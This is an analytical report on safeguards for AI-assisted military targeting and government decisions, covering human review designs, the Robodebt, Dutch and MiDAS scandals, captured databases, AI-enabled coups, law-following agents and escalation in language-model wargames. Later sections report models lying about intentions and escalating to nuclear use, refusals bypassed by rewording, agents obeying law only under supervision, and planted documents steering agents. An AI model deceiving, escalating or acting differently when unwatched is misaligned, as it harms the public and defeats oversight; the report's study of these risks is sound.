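| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | An opinion the software hasn't influenced | Reviewers repeat work the software has done | They give way once they see the answer |
| Planted test cases | A measure of how often reviewers catch errors | A few percent of their workload | The tests resemble only known attacks |
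| A cap on approvals per hour | Time | More reviewers or fewer decisions | An attacker fills the queue |
| A second team with its own sources | Information the attacker may not have reached | Scarce analysts and some delay | The sources turn out to share an origin |

**Judging before seeing the AI's advice** has some experimental support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people with designs that made them think before relying on AI, for instance by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a headquarters that lets users choose their own settings will probably lose the benefit.

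Holbrook's participants also judged first, and most of them still gave in when the robot disagreed. The software should therefore record the reviewer's first answer and allow a change only if the reviewer cites new evidence other than the machine's disagreement. If the reviewer and the machine still disagree, the case should go to someone else, who sees both reasons without knowing which came from the software.

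Reviewers also need evidence from outside the record the machine used. If they form their first opinion from the same false record, they will reach the same wrong answer as the machine, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

**Planted test cases** can help reviewers catch attacks, which are easier to miss because they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. To counter this, airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss.

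A headquarters that reviews 340 targets a day could add 17 false ones, increasing the workload by 5 percent. Individual scores would be imprecise at first. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. Over a month, the whole team would see 510 planted errors, enough to estimate its overall rate to within about four percentage points.

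The tests can also explain a low refusal rate. Officers who approve 99 percent of recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped reading. If they also approve the planted errors, they have either stopped reading or lack the information to see the problem. Comparing how often they approve obvious errors with how often they approve errors that only an outside source could expose would show which.

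Planted cases must never reach a weapon or a real person's payments. The software should block them at the last step even if everyone approves them, and staff should test that block before relying on it. Courts can use copies of closed files instead of inventing live cases. Someone outside the team should design the planted cases and change them often, since reviewers who learn to recognize them will catch only those.

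**A cap on approvals** is the simplest way to guarantee reviewers time for each decision. With a limit of four an hour, each decision gets an average of 15 minutes. A reviewer working ten hours could approve 40 targets, so nine reviewers could handle 340 a day. If each target needed two hours, the headquarters would need 68 reviewers. An agency that sends 2,000 notices a day would need 63 caseworkers on eight-hour shifts to spend 15 minutes on each. These staffing needs are modest compared with the cost of the strikes or the harm from wrongly stopped payments, so reviews that last seconds are hard to defend.

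The cap should apply to each person instead of the whole headquarters, or one officer could approve everything in a rush. It should limit only approvals, not refusals. Forces under attack would need an exception, and a supervisor should review every use of it afterwards, because an attacker could fake an emergency to trigger the exception. An enemy could also set out decoys to use up the reviewers' time. That might delay strikes on real targets, but delay is better than approving recommendations nobody has read.

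More time helps little if refusing is still harder than approving. Many systems let a user approve with one click but require a written reason for a refusal. In 2025, Jacob Beck and colleagues tested a similar burden on 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. A targeting system should require at least as much explanation for approving a strike as for refusing one, and commanders should not assess reviewers by how many targets they approve.

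**A second team** is the only one of the four designs that supplies new information, and the arithmetic above suggests that it protects best against a corrupted record. The team should receive the coordinates without the label and be asked what is there, because a team asked to confirm a naval base will tend to search for signs of one. It should use images, contacts and maps that were not used in the first recommendation, and report to a different commander.

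Few armies have enough analysts to do this for every target, so most have to choose which ones to check. If the second team can check 50 of 340 targets a day, a random selection would include only about 15 percent of the falsified ones. To focus on strikes that could harm many civilians, the team should select targets using information from outside the target record, such as a census map and the size of the planned bomb, because the record may falsely describe the area as empty. Some checks should still be random so that an attacker can't predict which targets will go unchecked.

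In legal cases, the person affected can often do much of the second team's work, because a claimant knows her own income and a tenant knows whether he received the notice. An agency that sends its evidence to that person before it stops a payment gains a reviewer with independent information for little more than the cost of a letter. This works only if the letter arrives and an official with the power to change the decision reads the reply.

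## Keeping legal decisions correctable and out of the wrong hands

Software that helps officials decide cases can do mass harm, because officials can use it to cut off families' incomes, detain travellers or cancel residents' legal status. A letter asking people to check the evidence against them protects them only if their answers can change the result. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, their answers often could not, and governments wrongly claimed money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

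These three disasters began as errors or bad policy, not outside attacks, and only the Dutch one is known to have involved machine learning. Where officials carried on after learning of the harm, the error or policy became misuse by the system's owner. An adversary could exploit the same weaknesses on purpose.

### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare department ran from July 2015 to November 2019. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department's software took the person's total earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the period the employer had named. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits. Averaging over the whole year gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing,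 so she appears to owe money for benefits she was entitled to.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that the system, which only had to do division, was not technically AI.

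The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past cases. The model scored applications for childcare benefit so that officials could check the riskiest ones, and the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the office's use of nationality discriminatory. But the worst harm came after the check, when parents had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). One couple's penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024). Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, although that number doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

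Michigan's MiDAS system decided unemployment claims and could accuse a claimant of fraud with no employee involved. It flagged 53,633 cases on its own between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that when the state reviewed some of these cases, 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Employees had played some part in about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) shows that the agency reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year. Human involvement therefore helped, but nearly half the accusations reviewed were still wrong.

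| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Averaged income, with no learned model | Full repayment for small mistakes, plus a learned risk model to select cases | Automated comparison of records |
| People harmed | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands of parents | At least 20,000 |
| Error rate | Unknown for individuals; averaging alone could not lawfully prove any debt | No overall figure | 93% in the first group reviewed, 47.5% in the later one |
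| Duration | Over four years | About 15 years (2004–2019) | Nearly two years |
| What stopped it | Two Federal Court cases | Journalists, members of parliament and a change of course by the highest administrative court | Lawsuits, press reports and a promise of staff checks |

The total number of false accusations in Michigan is uncertain. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* gives at least 20,000, while Bridge Michigan reports that 40,000 people were wrongly flagged. If the lower error rate held for all 28,000 later cases, those cases would add about 13,300 false accusations to the 20,000.

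### What an attacker could exploit

Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details if a person's income looked inconsistent. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and anyone who failed to disprove the figure owed the debt. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes people having to document pay from five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department.

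This reversed burden of proof would be very useful to an attacker. Suppose someone adds false income to 1 percent of the records behind 20,000 weekly notices, affecting 200 people a week. If 60 percent of them never respond, the attacker creates 120 false debts a week, or about 6,200 a year, without deceiving any officials. Changing people's addresses would raise that number. Under the older procedure, an officer would have caught many of the false records by calling the employer.

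MiDAS shows that an attacker might not need to plant false data. Records described by Government Technology point to a data import fault that meant the system often accused people without having all the relevant information. An attacker could have the same effect by blocking a data feed, and an auditor would not detect this by looking for false entries.

In the Dutch case, a family could lose years of benefits over one wrong detail, so an attacker would have needed to change very little. Correcting that detail in one place might not have been enough. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that authorities had shared unsubstantiated risk scores, which made the harm worse.

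This would have mattered less if appeals had worked quickly. Members of Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department complied in each case but kept using averaging on everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish those decisions. When an ombudsman investigated, officials misled him about the legal advice they had received. In August 2018 outside lawyers sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised. The scheme ended only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court.

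The harm estimate used earlier counts the days until someone detects an attack. For legal systems, an evaluator should instead count the days until someone stops the wrong decisions, because they can continue long after they are detected. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong Robodebts by January 2017, but the government kept creating them for almost three more years. Compensation takes even longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose an individual assessment should start receiving payments in mid-2028.

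The delay had human causes. The royal commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. An insider could use the same methods to protect an attack.

### Records that fall to a new ruler

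Capture is harder to correct because the people who could fix a wrong decision may want the harm it causes. It can happen without any change to the software, since an invader or a new government can inherit accurate records that an earlier government collected for ordinary reasons.

In 1940 the Netherlands had one of the most complete population registers in Europe, and its cards recorded religion. After the German invasion, the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and Dutch officials compiled the results. The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands, and roughly 102,000 of them died. About three quarters of the country's Jews were killed, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians attribute the difference not only to the register but also to the form of German rule, the cooperation of the police and the difficulty of escaping, so nobody can say how many more people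 would have survived if the register had been less complete.

Later attempts to destroy the records led to deaths. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry but ruined only a fraction of its cards, and the Germans executed twelve of those involved. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central file of identity cards, killing about 60 people.

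When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained access to systems that the United States and its allies had helped build. These included a payroll database with about half a million records of soldiers and police officers, and portable devices that identify people by fingerprints, irises and faces. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that a former commander had his fingerprints and irises scanned while the Taliban held him. The United Nations documented at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by mid-2023. The Taliban also had informants and paper files, and nobody has established how many of the killings began with a database search.

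Some devices got lost. In 2022, German researchers bought several on eBay, and one still contained the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from checkpoints, phones, cameras and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding neighbours.

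According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to what the bulletin calls "education and training" and criminally detained 706. If the bulletin is genuine, the platform contributed to about 16,400 detentions in that week, whereas MiDAS took nearly two years to produce at least 20,000 false accusations.

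The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabricated. It said the centres provided vocational training that helped prevent terrorism, and announced in December 2019 that everyone in them had graduated. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected that conclusion. The bulletin's figures are still hard to check from outside, but Human Rights Watch's analysis of the app doesn't depend on them.

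Better accuracy would do little to protect people from an agency that aims to detain a large part of a population. An agency that wants to find wrongly accused people can measure its false alarms and fix the software, but false alarms don't hinder mass detention, and more accurate identification may make escape harder.

### AI in American immigration enforcement

The United States still has independent courts and a press that can examine its systems, so the facts are better known and the legal argument is still open. The main dispute is about ELITE, a Palantir tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

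404 Media reported in January 2026, based on internal documents, that ELITE can map possible deportation targets, compile a dossier on each and assign a confidence score to each person's current address. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) add that later reporting and sworn testimony describe officers using it to find "target rich" areas. They ask whether this leads to sweeps without individual suspicion, and whether the people arrested can find out why agents came to them.

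DHS's own inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a much narrower tool. Language models extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and officers check the results before acting. DHS therefore decided that the tool is not "high-impact", a category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people.

Both accounts could be accurate if the inventory covers only the language model and the journalists described the whole application. That would make the classification less reassuring. Even an address is consequential, because it determines whose door the agents knock on. DHS could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many arrests began with an ELITE lead and how often officers rejected such leads.

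In January 2026, DHS classed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that its rules presumed to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The 51 included Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by face or fingerprint. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* presents it as a faster way to confirm identities when officers have limited information. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images. Officers had used the app since May 2025, but in January 2026 ICE still had no appeal process or adequate fail-safe for it.

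Federal rules required agencies to stop using high-impact tools that lacked these protections by 3 April. DHS updated its inventory in July and generally filled in the missing sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But it moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status and deleted the entries about that tool's safeguards. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their cases continued.

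Access to restricted information is the clearest opening for an attacker. Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE let new employees see restricted information in ELITE before they had passed background checks. A corrupt employee could look up a former partner or a witness, and might be able to sell addresses, though Loftus's report is not evidence that anyone did.

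American privacy law may already require a safeguard. If ELITE counts as a "matching program," the agencies need a written agreement, and people must have a chance to verify the information before the government acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of either, but they say the public evidence can't show whether the law applies. ICE might object that advance notice of a raid would let people flee. In that case, an independent official could check the address and identity before the raid, and the person could see the evidence immediately after the arrest and before any deportation.

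### Officials who can refuse

A leader who captures an agency still needs people to run it. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse, delay, resign or tell a journalist, and this limits even dictators. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do these people's work and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need their cooperation. Hidden loyalties in AI systems, of the kind researchers have built into test models, would make the danger harder to see.

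In the interview *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three routes to power: a military coup, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled force, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Courts and benefits agencies matter most for the third. A government could cancel its opponents' payments, licences or residence permits through thousands of individually unremarkable decisions.

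The historical evidence that officials provide a check is mixed. Refusal seems to be rare and often punished, but one official can free thousands of people by refusing. Almost all Dutch civil servants signed the declaration of ancestry that the German occupiers demanded in 1940. In 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office warned that the office had treated parents unlawfully, and her superiors ignored her. Robodebt's frontline staff could see the errors, but the scheme continued. However, leaked documents describe a county official in Xinjiang, Wang Yongzhi, who released more than 7,000 detainees on his own initiative. The Communist Party removed and prosecuted him.

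The coup argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, but far less capable systems can make routine legal decisions. Robodebt used simple arithmetic to remove compliance officers from most cases, and its designers left their division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. An agency could therefore lose the check its officials provide long before anyone could stage a coup with AI. Arrests and deportations still need officers, so there are more chances for someone to refuse.

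A leader who replaces officials with AI also takes a risk. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but the public would still need protection from leaders willing to take it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

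If AI takes over officials' work, one response is to give the AI some of their ability to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law, so that they would decline to do things that would be illegal for a person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before government agencies give AI agents any public power, someone should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

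Whoever controls an AI agent's files has considerable influence over what it considers lawful. Suppose an agent in the welfare department had been told to send out Robodebt notices in mid-2017. Its files contained a recent opinion from a government lawyer that averaging income was acceptable as a last resort, and an ombudsman's report that accepted the department's rules. An agent that trusted those documents would send the notices. If it could also read the statute, the department's 2014 advice and the unpublished tribunal decisions, it would have strong reasons to refuse.

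An adversary could exploit this with forged legal advice or hidden text like that in the Brazilian court filings. False documents could also persuade an agent that paying a benefit is illegal, and its refusal would then cut off the people it was meant to protect. An agent should therefore be more willing to refuse to take something away than to refuse to pay.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could give agents duties without making them legal persons, and finds a precedent in Spanish law, but doubts that developers can ensure agents keep obeying the law. An agent may comply during an evaluation and break the law once supervision weakens. Testing an agent with unlawful orders before purchase is worthwhile, but, as with backdoors, a clean result does not guarantee how the agent will behave later.

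Even perfect obedience to the law would not prevent harm when the law is unjust. The Dutch inquiry blamed parliament for passing harmful laws and the administrative courts for ignoring the results, so an agent that deferred to both would have demanded the money. The occupiers issued formal orders to register Jews. Xinjiang's government amended a regional regulation in 2018 to authorise its centres. An agent could give constitutional rights or international law priority over such rules, but somebody would have to decide when, and a private company that decided this for a government's agents would gain a great deal of power. Human officials face the same dilemma, but thousands of them can reach different answers, whereas copies of one model will probably all reach the same one.

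A narrower version looks more practical. The agent would stop and alert an independent court or inspector if an order contradicted a ruling, lacked a named legal basis, or would take income, liberty or status from an unusually large number of people. It would not have to settle hard legal questions. In 2017 the tribunal's rulings could have triggered such a stop. This safeguard would help most where the courts are still independent, and very little in Xinjiang. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes law-following agents only as "plausibly desirable", which seems about right given these problems.

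### Notice, reasons and the burden of proof

Several cheaper safeguards would have shortened all three benefit scandals. People need to know what the agency believes, which records it used, how it calculated the amount and how to respond. Michigan's auditor found that poor notice had prevented people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Robodebt's notices did not explain the calculation.

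Notice won't help someone who has moved, so agencies must never treat silence as proof. Allens Hub (2023), a research centre that made a submission about Robodebt, listed a clear burden of proof on the deciding agency among its requirements for automated decisions. An agency that gets no reply should have to confirm the facts with the employer or another independent source. This takes staff time and will leave some real overpayments unrecovered, but it also removes the weakness most useful to an attacker in the attack on pay records described above.

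The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that outside experts can examine them. Cheats and attackers can also learn from published rules what to avoid. The public's need to check a rule should outweigh that risk when the rule determines how much somebody owes. An agency has a better case for keeping its fraud detection thresholds from the public, provided that an independent auditor can see them.

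### Pausing enforcement

The royal commission also recommended that the welfare agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. Waiting usually costs the government little. Robodebt took just under A$2,000 on average from each person who paid. At 5 percent interest, a six-month delay on that amount costs the government about A$50, plus whatever it loses on people who never pay. A poor family that has to pay the A$2,000 immediately could lose its home.

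Deportation gives a stronger reason to pause, since winning an appeal from another country may not restore a job or reunite a family. Pausing detention is harder to justify because some people would flee if released, so a judge should examine the evidence within days. These safeguards only work if the agency obeys the judge. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) quotes a statement that ICE probably violated more court orders in January 2026 than some agencies have in their existence.

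Pausing decisions only for people who appeal also leaves everyone else unprotected. Agencies should have to suspend the whole method when enough of its decisions prove wrong. Appeals alone give a distorted error rate because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so an outside auditor should also check a random sample of decisions. In the MiDAS group with a 93 percent error rate, a random sample of ten cases would have contained about nine wrong accusations, so an afternoon of checking could have cut short a problem that lasted nearly two years.

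An attacker could file false appeals to trigger the suspension. The random sample makes that harder, and suspending only new debts, while benefits continue, would limit what the attacker gains.

### Limiting data and dividing control

Data that an agency never collected can't fall into the wrong hands. A rule requiring deletion protects people less, because the agency may not follow it. Computable reports that the Dutch tax office should have erased data on dual nationality by January 2014 but kept and used it, and that the data protection regulator fined the office €2.75 million. The regulator's head also said the office had misled the investigation several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. Auditors therefore need to search the database themselves instead of relying on the agency's answers.

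One drawback is that an authority with no data on people's nationality or religion will find it harder to show that its software discriminates. A statistics office can check for this by studying a sample with the names removed, without giving caseworkers a searchable list.

Under split control, no office can use a sensitive system alone. A court might hold one of two keys needed for a bulk search, or one agency might keep identities while another keeps case histories. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which limits what one company or one model with a hidden loyalty can do. But if someone captured a database, different models searching it would still find the same people.

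Divided control defends well against an insider or an agency head who faces resistance from other institutions. It adds delay, so emergency searches need an exception that a judge reviews afterwards. It fails against an occupier who controls both offices and can threaten both key holders. Keeping one key in another country would help if officials there would refuse to hand it over.

### Planning to delete

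Governments should decide in advance how to destroy the records most useful to a hostile successor. The quickest method is to keep them encrypted and destroy every copy of the key, because nobody then has to find and wipe each disk. This method would have protected the people whose data turned up on eBay, but not anyone whose records an enemy had already copied in readable form.

Deleting everything could cause mass harm too. People need registers to prove their citizenship, pensions and property, and an enemy who learned of a plan to delete them might fake an invasion to trigger it. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases in Luxembourg so that it can recover data lost at home. A country could keep proof of entitlements abroad and destroy only the local data that reveals a person's religion, ethnicity, past employment or biometrics.

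Deciding when to delete the payroll is the hard part, because officials who expect to hold out for another month will want to keep using it, and deleting it may look like an admission of defeat. The plan should name several people, including someone outside the capital, who can each start deleting the most dangerous fields, and they should practise on a copy. Portable devices need a separate rule, such as erasing themselves after a few days without contact with a trusted server, because nobody will have time to collect them during an evacuation.

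## Preventing deception from escalating a conflict

The harm estimates so far include only the people hurt by the first wrong decisions. If a wrong decision harms another state's forces or citizens, that state may strike back. The conflict could then escalate as each side retaliates, killing far more people than the original mistake.

The US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, after an analyst asked an AI chatbot about the ship's cargo. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the chatbot drew on classified and public data and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing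 when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026) broke the story. One of its four anonymous sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war", a remark that The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeats. That may overstate the danger, since China might have responded to a boarding with protests rather than force. The episode was an accident, but an adversary could have tried to cause the same result by planting a false cargo manifest where the chatbot would find it.

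### A false warning of attack

The simplest path to an unwanted war starts with a false report of an attack. Software rates the report as credible, and a commander with minutes to respond orders a real attack on a state that had done nothing.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

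Petrov's case, which people often cite as proof that a human can stop a machine's mistake, differs from a deliberate deception. His main clue was that the reported attack looked implausible, and an adversary would try to fake a convincing one. Petrov also had no power to launch anything, so his superiors might have stopped the error even if he had believed the warning. The Soviet system followed fixed rules, whereas a modern system could compare the satellite's report with other evidence much faster, which would help if commanders used the time saved for checking.

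False warnings can also involve conventional attacks. After the United States struck Iran in early 2026, fake videos showed attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and one user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* notes that US Central Command refuted the videos. American commanders could check the claim by contacting the ship, but an allied government or an isolated Iranian unit would have found that harder to do.

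A false video can also mislead because of who posts it. OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026), a machine-written database entry, describes a video that President Trump posted at a time of tension. It showed an American attack on Iran's main oil export hub that had not happened. Software that scans social media for signs of war would normally give more weight to an official account than to an unknown one, and this account belonged to the man who would order such an attack.

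### A third party that stages an incident

In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. India's real foreign minister denied making the call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison, which would mean that he deliberately brought two nuclear-armed states closer to war.

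A third party who wants to start a war needs an event that both states notice, evidence that makes each blame the other, and a response before anyone investigates. AI makes the event easier to stage, because software can now imitate a minister's voice. It can also make commanders more likely to respond before an investigation if they use its faster analysis to act sooner.

Software that identifies attackers by their habits may also help provide evidence, but forged traces could mislead it. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malicious code that contained traces of a North Korean group's work. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the traces were forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Russia denied involvement. A program that only matched new code against known groups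 could have attributed the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

Two states' systems might both identify the wrong culprit because they would be analyzing the same planted evidence. More analysis of that evidence wouldn't help much, but contacting the accused government might. The third party that planted the evidence also takes a risk, since both states could unite against it if they discover the deception.

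### Two automated systems that react to each other

A conflict can also escalate when each side's software treats the other's response as a new attack. If each side answers with 90 percent of the force it thinks it faced, the violence falls to 35 percent of its starting level after ten responses. But if an adversary makes every move look 25 percent larger than it is, each response is 112.5 percent of the one before (0.9 × 1.25), and the violence more than triples after ten responses.

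Real leaders don't follow a fixed ratio, but the example shows how a modest, steady exaggeration could turn a fading conflict into a growing one. The speed of the responses determines whether anyone can step in. Leaders have ten days to notice the pattern if each response takes a day, but less than two hours if each takes ten minutes.

A runaway exchange between machines has already happened in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, an investment fund's program began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices, at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause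 in trading helped stop the fall.

Deception may have made the crash worse. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. American authorities said his orders contributed to the crash, although experts dispute how much.

In a stock market flash crash, exchanges can pause trading for everybody and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, but no authority can pause two armies or reverse the deaths they cause. The comparison exaggerates the danger in another respect, because ships and troops move far more slowly than share prices. A military "flash crash" is most plausible between systems that can act without approval, such as air defences or cyber weapons. Decision support systems react only as fast as people approve their recommendations, though approvals that take seconds do little to slow them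 down.

### Wargames played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five now-obsolete language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. They ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases these ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

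In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds.

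| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more violent. The models never used any of their eight options for making concessions or surrendering. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 25 percent of the time.

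GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Different scenarios had different deadlines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, an adversary might push a model towards more violent advice by creating a false deadline, for example by faking signs that an attack is an hour away.

### Why the results differ so much

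Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and found much less escalation. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model selected nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

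GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain the whole gap. Part of the gap arises because a side makes about 16 decisions in Payne's average game, so a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each decision would add up to a 28 percent chance per game. The rest probably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's games had winners and losers, and in some of the instructions Payne told a model that its opportunity "may not come again" or described a leader as unpredictable. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time, with no game to win.

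Rewording a request can also overcome a model's refusal. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a single move in a conflict where only their own side had nuclear weapons. Several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues also report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

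The models' answers varied even when the wording stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

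These studies can't show whether models are more dangerous than people, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players for comparison. Another experiment compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options, and Jensen and colleagues summarise it as finding that the models could be more aggressive. There is no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide whether to use force, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. The experiments are more useful for warning about the advice a model might give than for forecasting war.

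### Wargames and false information

Payne's simulation did let the models lie to each other about their intentions. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low. Once it moved to more dangerous actions, it exceeded its stated intentions 60 to 70 percent of the time. Its opponents failed to adjust, although they had a record of its earlier moves. In another game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini took this as a pattern, predicted a conventional attack, and then faced a nuclear one.

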